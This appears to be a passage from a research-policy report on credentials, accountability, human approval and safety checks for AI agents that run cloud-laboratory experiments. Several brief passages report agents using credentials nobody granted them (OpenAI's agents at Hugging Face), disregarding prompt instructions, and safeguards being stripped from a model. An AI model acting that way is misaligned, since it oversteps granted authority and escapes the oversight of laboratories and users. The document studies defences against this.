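Suppose the polymer group's design agent needs the cloud laboratory to make sample P17 and bend it at −30 °C. The laboratory's own agent books the equipment. The credentials below are simplified, with invented field names.

1. The lead scientist logs in to the university's identity service with a security key.
2. The scientist sets limits for the design agent, and the service signs a credential that contains them: `{"id": "c1", "for": "lead-scientist", "agent": "design-4", "may": ["make", "bend"], "max_temp_C": 80, "max_usd": 2000, "expires": "17:00"}`
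3. The design agent does not forward this credential. It asks the service for a narrower one that the laboratory's agent can use for a single job: `{"id": "c2", "parent": "c1", "for": "lead-scientist", "agent": "lab-9", "may": ["make P17", "bend P17"], "max_temp_C": 60, "max_usd": 400, "expires": "14:15"}`
4. The laboratory's agent presents c2 when it books the reactor. A separate program at the laboratory checks the university's signature, the expiry time and the limits, then applies the laboratory's own rules. It saves both credential numbers with the job.
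5. If the scientist notices a mistake, the university cancels c1, which also cancels c2. The laboratory can block c2 itself if the orders look wrong.

Authority must never grow along the chain. If *A₁* and *A₂* are the sets of actions that credentials c1 and c2 allow, and *t₁* and *t₂* are their expiry times, the service should sign c2 only if *A₂ ⊆ A₁* and *t₂ ≤ t₁*. The service would reject a request for a credential that allows 200 °C because c1 allows at most 80 °C.

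Cancelling a credential may not take effect at once, because the university's signature on c2 still looks valid. The laboratory has to ask the university whether c2 is still good or wait for it to expire. If it asks every five minutes, a cancelled credential can keep working for up to five minutes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest signed delegations that last for a single call, which some commercial systems already issue. These suit a database query better than a three-day synthesis, where the credential can authorise only the start. Cancelling the credential after that would not stop the synthesis or cool the reactor, so the laboratory needs a separate way to stop the work.

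Many of the tools for identifying agents and delegating authority to them already exist. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another service on someone's behalf, can issue limited credentials, and MCP relies on it. SPIFFE gives programs cryptographic identities. Newer specifications add finer limits and carry the details of a delegation from one agent to the next, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

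### Where the chain breaks

People often skip these steps to get an agent working quickly. Each shortcut removes something an investigator would need.

| Shortcut | What the laboratory can't establish afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the scientist's password | Whether the scientist or the agent placed the order |
| Several agents share an account | Which agent placed it |
| The agent carries a permanent key | Whether the sender was the agent or someone who had copied the key |
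| The agent has a general "researcher" role | Whether the scientist meant to allow this experiment |
| A helper agent has no identity of its own | Which agent changed the order, and on whose instructions |

Permanent keys are especially risky because people leave them in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. NIST recommends short-lived credentials and Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a method that requires the sender to also prove that it holds a matching secret key. The proof requirement stops a thief who has copied only the credential, but not one who controls the computer where the secret key is stored.

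An agent may also look for credentials that nobody gave it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used other customers' credentials. Tight limits on the design agent would therefore achieve little if the university left an old administrator key on the same computer. An agent that can ask its user questions might also ask for a password, which MCP's rules warn against.

Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent starts helpers. Suppose the design agent starts a helper to write the heating program, and the helper raises the temperature. If both act as "design-4", the vendor can't tell from the order which agent to fix. Giving every agent a permanent identity is difficult because agents can copy themselves, create others or alter their own software, and Tomašev and colleagues regard it as an open research question. One operator could also run many agents under different names and make them look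 like independent reviewers.

Accountability may not require agents to have permanent identities. A helper agent can exist for two minutes as long as its credential names the agent that created it and the institution responsible for both.

### Attribute-based access control

A cloud laboratory can't keep an account for every agent at every university. With attribute-based access control, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend for work across institutions, it decides each request from facts about the requester, the action, the equipment and the circumstances. A rule for the reactor might read:

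*Allow if the university is a partner, the scientist's safety training is current, the temperature is within the credential's limit and a technician is on shift.*

If the technician leaves at six, a request made at five would pass, but the same request made after six would fail. A rule based only on roles, such as "visiting chemists may use the reactor", would have allowed the later request.

The laboratory has to trust the university for some of these facts. "Current safety training" could mean a week of supervised practice at one university and a video at another, so the institutions must agree on what each attribute means.

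Separate permissions can also combine to give an agent too much access. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Two files might each be harmless but together reveal an unpublished formula, and checking each file separately would not detect this.

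### NIST's project and milestone M18

Booth and colleagues wrote their paper for a planned project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide. They ask basic questions about what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last beyond one task, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

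Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a November conference session, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project was still at the planning stage then. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") summarizes the responses and provides an online resource hub, but the draft project description is still to come. NIST's wider initiative on agent standards also includes research on agent identity.

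The project's three suggested uses are office work, security and software development, none of which is scientific. The project will start with agents inside an organisation and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a reasonable place to begin because businesses can control their own agents more easily, but the guide may not help a cloud laboratory that receives an order from a university it has never dealt with.

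AISLE milestone M18 addresses that case. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues added it in July 2026 to cover agent identity and governance across institutions. They targeted it for the roadmap's second year but set no test for completing it. A university and two laboratories could run a job together, cancel the credential halfway through and measure how long each laboratory continues to accept commands. Staff at either laboratory should then be able to trace the order to a person without asking for the university's logs.

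### The responsibility map

Perfect credentials would not have prevented the accident in branch B, because it could have happened without anyone exceeding their permissions. The records would show who approved what, but not who should have caught the hazard.

King proposes that the institution draw up a "responsibility map" assigning seven jobs before anyone switches the system on. King wants responsibility to depend on who controls the action, who knows the risk, who can prevent harm, and who has formal duties. Here is one possible map for the polymer project.

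| Job | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise experiments | Lead scientist for routine tests; the laboratory's safety manager as well for new reactions | Approving each class of experiment and its limits |
| Monitor them | A named group member for the agents; the laboratory's shift supervisor for the equipment | Watching for unexpected orders and readings |
| Suspend the system | Either monitor, or any technician present | Stopping work without asking permission |
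| Verify conclusions | A chemist who did not set up the agents | Checking data against the laboratory's file and testing a new sample |
| Investigate failures | The university for false results; an outside safety expert for accidents | Access to everyone's logs, including the vendor's |
| Report incidents | Lead scientist to the journal and funder; the laboratory to the safety regulator | Meeting deadlines set in advance |
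| Answer for the outcome | The university for the research, the laboratory for workplace safety, the vendor for the agents' design | Explaining what happened and accepting the consequences |

The polymer map covers the university and two other organisations. Those two would have to accept their duties in their contracts, because the university can't impose duties on them by naming them in a table.

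A map can also assign a job to someone who can't do it. King warns that a nominal approver can create an "illusion of accountability" and says an approver needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. The lead scientist in branch B lacked the competence to spot the hazard. The university could have discovered this before the first experiment by having the scientist review a few protocols with known dangers.

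Another risk is that blame falls on the people with the least control. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system "autonomous" hides the human decisions behind it, including who set its permissions and who chose to deploy it. They also point out that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on junior workers who correct the systems' mistakes and may be held liable for them. A map that named only the technician who loaded the reactor would make this worse, so it should also name whoever set the agents' temperature limit.

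### Contract terms and insurance

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to delegate work to one another through smart contracts, which could include terms for failed experiments, such as one that damages equipment because the task was badly specified. Reviewers would examine the records to decide whether the design or the execution was at fault. In the polymer project, the university might pay if the protocol was unsafe, and the laboratory might pay if it didn't follow the protocol.

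Branch B doesn't fit this division well. The laboratory followed a dangerous protocol exactly, so the university would pay for the damaged reactor even though the laboratory could have refused the job. A better contract would also require the laboratory to screen orders, and would divide the cost if it failed to.

Such terms would be useful for the reactor because the EU's product rules exclude property used only for professional purposes. The terms would not bind the injured technician or the manufacturer, because neither agreed to them. The agents can't be parties either, so any contract is between the organisations behind them.

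The university might then dispute whether its agent had authority to accept the terms. Credential c1 lets the design agent spend up to $2,000, but the agent could use it to accept a contract that makes the university liable for a $200,000 reactor. The credential therefore needs a limit on liability as well as on spending.

Insurance could cover some of the larger losses. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that automatically check a requester's insurance, budget and ethical permissions when it asks to use another institution's data. A cloud laboratory could make the same check before accepting an order, but it would have to confirm that the policy covers mistakes by AI agents. Insurers would probably find such policies hard to price, because they have few past accidents to learn from and a model update can change how an agent behaves.

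### Matching autonomy to the action

Contracts and insurance mostly determine who pays after something goes wrong. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose reducing the chance of harm by matching an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action. King would also consider uncertainty and the system's past performance. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* similarly argues for "graded autonomy", in which AI can run the whole research cycle at machine speed but human priorities still guide it.

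| Action | Cost | Serious but plausible outcome | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for papers | A few cents | Wasted time | Yes | The agent |
| Repeat an approved bend test | $50 | A lost sample | Mostly | The agent, within a daily budget |
| Send unpublished data to a supplier | Almost nothing | A leaked formula | No | Lead scientist |
| Make a new compound | $400 | An injury | No | Lead scientist and safety manager |

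Sending the data costs almost nothing and can't physically hurt anyone, but nobody can take it back. Averaging these three factors would make sending it look safe, so how much freedom the agent gets should depend on the most worrying factor alone.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would give an agent more autonomy only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. This approach works better for minor failures than for rare, serious ones. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without an accident, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be acceptable for lost samples. Showing that the rate of serious injuries is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Few laboratories will run that many dangerous reactions with one version of an agent, and an update to the model weakens the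 earlier evidence. A good record alone therefore can't justify removing human approval for the most dangerous work.

### What people can review at machine speed

Agents in Anthropic's enzyme search completed a session every 82 seconds on average, so anyone checking each session as it finished would have had to keep up that pace for almost a day.

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that aims to turn a hypothesis into a draft paper with at most ten human interventions. People remain responsible for the draft's novelty, correctness and citations, and for the decision to publish. They can inspect the intermediate files the system saves, but a researcher who steps in only ten times may have a lot to check at the end.

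Asking for approval more often can lead people to approve requests without thinking. NIST compares this to an attack in which hackers send someone login requests until that person approves one just to make the requests stop. If the design agent asks permission for every file it opens, the lead scientist may get used to clicking "allow" and do the same for a dangerous reaction. The record would then contain very little evidence of human judgement, even with a human approval for every step.

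Even careful reviewers don't always improve the result. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the person, human involvement often made the result worse. This is a good reason not to add a person to every step, but a reviewer who slightly slows routine work may still be worthwhile if they prevent an explosion.

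People can review more effectively if they set limits in advance and look only at the exceptions. Suppose the polymer agents take 1,000 actions a day. A person who reviewed each one for 30 seconds would need more than eight hours. If software checks the routine actions against the credentials and sends 20 unusual or hazardous ones to a person, that person can review each for ten minutes and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. NIST mentions a related idea, in which a user approves a "flight plan" of actions before the agent starts.

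This still depends on the software recognising which 20 actions matter. The reviewers also need to stay in practice. King points out that people lose skills as they delegate more, yet the cases that reach them are likely to be the hardest.

### Whether science needs autonomous agents

Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, questions the need for these arrangements. He argues in a Newsday opinion article that science doesn't need autonomous AI. He would have AI check and strengthen people's work, which he calls "AI in the loop", rather than have people check AI's work.

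His best argument is that claims that autonomous AI saves money often leave out the cost of supervising it and correcting its mistakes. Suppose agents save the polymer group 40 hours on a paper, but review takes 15 hours and there is a 10% chance of an error that takes 200 hours to correct. Review and correction then take an average of 15 + 0.1 × 200 = 35 hours, so the group saves only five. If the chance of an error is 15%, it loses five hours on average. Injuries and other people's losses would be additional.

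Hosseini also doubts that safeguards will hold, citing a Financial Times investigation in which freely available software removed a model's protections in less than ten minutes. This is a serious problem for safeguards inside a model, but less so for limits that the laboratory enforces with its own software, because changing the model doesn't change those limits.

He is less convincing when he says that science does not need autonomy. A tool that only checked human work probably would not have found the repeating pattern in the enzyme search, although the value of that discovery is still uncertain.

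The polymer group can choose differently for each step. It could let agents search the literature on their own. For synthesis, it could follow Hosseini's approach, with a qualified chemist writing the protocol and an agent looking for hazards the chemist missed. This would make synthesis somewhat slower, but a mistake at that step could injure someone.

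## Safety checks between a digital design and a physical experiment

A laboratory has several chances to stop a dangerous step before anyone gets hurt, no matter who writes the protocol. The table lists them in the polymer group's order in branch B, from the design agent to the reactor.

| Point | Who or what can stop the instruction | Example of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The laboratory's staff or ordering software | The customer is unknown |
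| Simulation | Software that runs the protocol on a model of the equipment | A flask would overflow |
| Approval | A qualified person | The reaction is new and irreversible |
| Command | The instrument's software interface | A value is missing or out of range |
| Controller | Limits built into the instrument | The heater has reached its maximum |
| Run | Separate sensors that can cut heat or reagents | The temperature is rising too fast |
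| Emergency | Anyone in the room | Someone smells smoke |

### What an instrument declares about itself

Two device standards cover the command step. One is SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation), an open standard for controlling laboratory devices. According to CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on* manual, each device offers a set of features, and an XML file describes their properties, commands and parameters. A property is a value such as the serial number or current temperature. A command is an action, and its parameters are the information it needs.

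Each parameter has a type, such as text or a whole number, and whoever writes the feature can add a unit and limits. In simplified form, a heating command might read:

`SetTemperature(target: real number, unit: °C, minimum: -40, maximum: 150)`

If a SiLA 2 feature declared a maximum temperature below 200 °C, a request for 200 °C would fail before it reached the heater. These limits are optional, so a feature that declared only "real number" would let the request through. SiLA 2 also has no information about what is in the flask, and 120 °C may be safe for one mixture and dangerous for another.

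OPC UA is a general standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. According to the OPC Foundation, its laboratory profile, the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS), describes each instrument in two ways. The hardware view covers physical parts, such as the lid and rotor of a centrifuge, with their installation dates, condition and calibration status. The functional view covers what the instrument can do. It groups sensors, controllers and other functions into units that report their current state, and usually only one user can operate a unit at a time. An agent could use this information to avoid a balance with an expired calibration or wait for a busy reactor.

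OPC UA can also give the normal range of a value, but a device may accept, reject or trim a value outside that range, so a laboratory has to test what its own reactor does. Neither standard specifies which reactions are safe, who may approve them or when a technician should leave the room. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that most instruments still come without any standard control interface.

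### Limits in the controller

A laboratory can prevent an agent from changing the code that drives its instruments. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting agents to laboratory hardware, the agent picks from a list of named commands and supplies the values, but it cannot rewrite the device code during an experiment. The laboratory is still responsible for interlocks, which block an operation unless a condition holds. For example, an interlock might keep a heater off while the reactor door is open.

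A limit on the requested temperature does not limit the temperature the mixture reaches, because a reaction can produce its own heat. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

*ΔT = Qc / (ρcₚ)*

where *Q* is the heat released per mole, *c* is the number of moles per litre, *ρ* is the density and *cₚ* is the heat capacity. Suppose the polymer reaction releases 200 kJ per mole, the flask holds 2 moles per litre, and warming a litre by 1 °C takes 1.8 kJ. The rise is then 400/1.8, or about 222 °C. A reactor at the 60 °C that the laboratory agent's credential allows could reach about 280 °C.

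Switching off the heater would not prevent this. A better design adds one reagent slowly and cuts its supply if the temperature climbs too fast. If only a tenth of the reagent is unreacted in the flask, the possible temperature rise falls to about 22 °C.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, proposes a filter that corrects an agent's commands continuously. Let *h = T_max − T* be the margin between the highest safe temperature and the current one. The filter picks the command closest to the agent's that also satisfies

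*dh/dt ≥ −γh*

so the temperature may rise no faster than *γh*. With a maximum of 80 °C and *γ* of 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 2 °C a minute at 60 °C but only 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C. If the agent asks for 5 °C a minute at 60 °C, the filter reduces it to 2 °C.

This guarantee holds only if the cooling is strong enough and the model of the reaction is accurate. If the reaction heats the mixture by 5 °C a minute and the cooler can lower its temperature by only 3 °C a minute, no command will keep the mixture below the limit.

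### Simulation before execution

Google researchers built VERID, a system that requires each block of commands to be simulated before it runs on real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, a software model that stays matched to the equipment and tracks the position of every plate, the liquid in every well and the supply of pipette tips. VERID runs each block on a new copy of the twin and stops the real run if, for example, a pipette would enter a covered plate or draw from an empty well.

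In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four.

Another fault passed the simulation. An agent was diluting dyes by half at each of 11 steps, but most dyes came out only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker per step. At 1.45 times per step, the final dilution would be about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching the side-view video saw that the tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and that some were pressed against the floor. Raising the tips and changing how they mixed brought the dilution factor per step to between 1.92 and 1.99. The simulator did not model how liquid behaved at the bottom of a well, so it could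 not have predicted the error.

Delley and colleagues used only dye and water in these tests, so the tests did little to check VERID's rules on which chemicals may mix.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested chemical rules directly, although only in simulation. The system translates written safety rules into checks that run before each robot action. For example, a rule against mixing two substances becomes a list of the substances, the actions it covers (such as pouring), the condition to check and the response. If the destination container already holds one of the substances, the check blocks the robot from adding the other.

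The team replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Turning the system on raised the number of unsafe scenarios caught from 7 to 41, but it also wrongly flagged 7 of the safe ones. With perfect translations of the rules, it would have caught 54. It had no suitable type of check for the other 16, which included reactions that give off heat, the hazard in branch B.

The paper's abstract reports a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. This compares an early version of the rule translator with the final one, so it does not measure the benefit of having checks over having none. A separate simulated pouring test compared attempts with and without the safety system. Rule violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt when the system was on.

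### Human approval for irreversible steps

Human approval is most useful just before an irreversible step. *PUDA* can require an agent to explain a planned action and wait for a person to approve it before heating a reactor, applying a voltage, moving an instrument or using up a sample.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a chemistry robot that also requires someone to be physically present. A technician must complete the set-up before any series of experiments can start, and the technician's controls work only at the robot's own computer, so a remote agent cannot do it. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the robot waits for a person, and restarting the server does not reset the fault count.

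Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, suggested to the biotechnology magazine GEN that agents be given a simple instruction: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This would help with an agent that improvises, but it would not have helped in branch B, where the dangerous reaction was in the protocol. An agent can also disregard an instruction in its prompt, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the laboratory's own software should enforce the rule.

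The US federal safety standard for laboratories that use hazardous chemicals requires an employer's written safety plan to state which operations need prior approval, but it lets the employer choose them. A cloud laboratory could require approval for every reaction whose possible temperature rise exceeds a set limit, and show the approver that rise alongside the reactor's cooling capacity.

### Sensors the agent does not control

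An agent that relies on one faulty thermometer can reason correctly and still overheat a reactor, so Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want independent measurements. The independent sensor needs to be able to stop the equipment itself, because an alarm that only messages the agent depends on the agent's response.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) adds independent checks to the OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that cannot detect whether it has picked up any liquid. Before a run, a language model compares the robot's code with 22 rules for biological tests, such as using a fresh tip for a control sample. The team tested this on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a deliberate error. The best version scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. It also helped reveal that two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, which came from official tutorials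 and a public library, wrongly reused tips.

During a run, a camera records the pipette and software compares the images with those from normal runs. The team deliberately introduced faults and repeated each test five times.

| Planted fault | Caught with the standard setting | Caught when an AI model reviewed every well |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not reported |
| Too little red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
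| Too little yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Reviewing every well would cost an estimated $10.33 per plate, compared with $1.63 for the standard setting. Five tests are also very few, and the 95% Wilson interval for five successes in five tests is 57% to 100%.

The robot took about 13 seconds to stop because it paused only between commands. That is fast enough to save most of a plate of samples, which is what Setty and colleagues designed the system to do, but much too slow for a violent reaction. A mixture warming by 2 °C a second would gain 26 °C in that time, so a reactor needs a cut-off that acts immediately instead of waiting for the current command to finish.

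*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary, depth and infrared cameras to monitor a laboratory for fires, injured workers and missing protective equipment. The system can warn staff and steer mobile robots away from a fire or an exit. On data from a laboratory with three such robots, it scored 88% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for its decisions. These scores make it useful as an additional check, but they are too low for a laboratory to rely on the system alone.

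### What could have protected the technician

Several of these checks would have passed the protocol in branch B. The requested 60 °C is within the instrument's limits, and a simulator that tracks only volumes and positions would not have detected a problem. The lead scientist approved the protocol but lacked the expertise to spot the hazard.

A heat calculation before approval would have had a better chance, provided the agents or the laboratory had reliable data on the reaction. For a new compound, they might not. Without such data, the laboratory could have started with a few millilitres and measured the heat before making the full batch.

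If the reaction still ran away, a separate temperature sensor could have cut the reagent supply and started emergency cooling. The most dependable protection for the technician would have been a closed reactor behind a shield, with a door that stayed locked until the mixture had cooled. This would work even if everyone had misjudged the chemistry, but it would not save the reactor, and the laboratory would have to prevent anyone from overriding the lock to save time.

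### Screening customers and orders

Accident checks are not designed to detect misuse, and a procedure that is safe to run can still make a harmful product. DNA synthesis companies have the most experience with this problem. Many check that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a legitimate use for the order. Software also compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The company can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it.

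Cloud laboratories need similar customer checks, but their orders are harder to assess. An order may be a long list of ordinary operations that serve many purposes, so the reviewer has to understand the whole experiment.

Cong considers the risk of an AI system causing physical harm fairly low, because the system would need a human accomplice to make and release anything dangerous. He told GEN that AI is "still incapable" where physical execution is involved, and pointed to the many inspections and quality controls in manufacturing. But those controls apply mostly to products for sale and less to research samples. A cloud laboratory's staff could also help make something dangerous without knowing it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language-model agent learned a cloud laboratory's scripting language from its documentation and carried out chemical reactions from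 start to finish.

A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND proposed customer checks and a security consortium for cloud laboratories. The consortium would follow the example of the DNA synthesis industry, where members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed on a common screening procedure. It could set minimum checks for cloud laboratories, and its members could share the cost of expert reviewers.

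The scheme's weakness is that companies could choose not to join. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 legitimate orders a year and its screening wrongly flags 1% of them. At half an hour each, staff would spend 500 hours reviewing those 1,000 orders. A competitor that did no screening would avoid this staff cost and deliver sooner. A legal requirement to screen would remove that advantage, although small laboratories would feel the cost most.

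### Which checks are mandatory

In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers, as a condition of federal research funding, to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for a funding condition, which does not cover companies that spend their own money.

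The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for sellers of certain biotechnology products. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the act before it becomes law.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting staff from hazardous chemicals | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
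| Export licences for certain materials, equipment and technology | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Controls on holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Mandatory | Mandatory | Varies by country |
| Screening DNA orders | Funding condition, under revision since May 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a law proposed |
| Customer checks designed for cloud laboratories | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
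| SiLA 2, OPC UA and simulated runs | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Some general laws fill part of the gap. Sanctions rules, for example, ban business with certain people and organisations, which gives a cloud laboratory a strong reason to check its customers' names. But in July 2026 Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still described screening between digital design and physical execution as "largely voluntary".

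### Orders that cross borders

The RAND report pointed out that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. Suppose the polymer group is in Germany and the cloud laboratory is in California. US workplace law protects the technician, but US funding conditions do not apply to a German group without US funding. The German authorities can question the lead scientist but cannot inspect the reactor in California.

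Export controls were easier to apply when research crossed borders mainly as goods, which customs officers can inspect. Here the group sends a file and may receive only measurements in return. Sending technical information abroad can legally count as an export, but it is up to the laboratory and the customer to recognise that a licence applies.

Identity checks are also harder, because the Californian laboratory may not know whether a foreign institution is genuine or who there is responsible for safety. If something goes wrong, investigators may need another government's help to obtain the agents' logs. Device standards could help a little with the records. The OPC Foundation recommends a format for an instrument's location that can specify the country, building and room, which would show where each step took place. Countries could help more by agreeing to recognise each other's customer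 checks, but they would first have to settle what those checks include.

### Milestone M17 and the programmable cloud laboratories

AISLE milestone M17 calls for screening between digital design and physical execution. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues added it in July 2026, with a target date in the roadmap's first year. They also want audits and a reliable way for people to override agents.

The original plan, *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025), included some of these safety checks. It called for digital twins to check workflows (M3) and for operators to be able to override agents that send robots out-of-specification commands (M4). Both milestones were still open a year later.

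A US National Science Foundation programme could put M17 into practice. It aims to build a network of programmable cloud laboratories that researchers can use remotely, with shared standards for data and AI. As the funder, the foundation could require every site to use the same customer checks and to keep its own right to refuse an order. Without that right, a mistaken approval at one site could give a customer access to all of them.

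M17 has no pass mark yet. The network could set one by sending its sites harmless test orders that should trigger a review. It could measure how many of these reach a qualified person, how long legitimate orders wait, and how many seconds the equipment takes to stop after a stop command.
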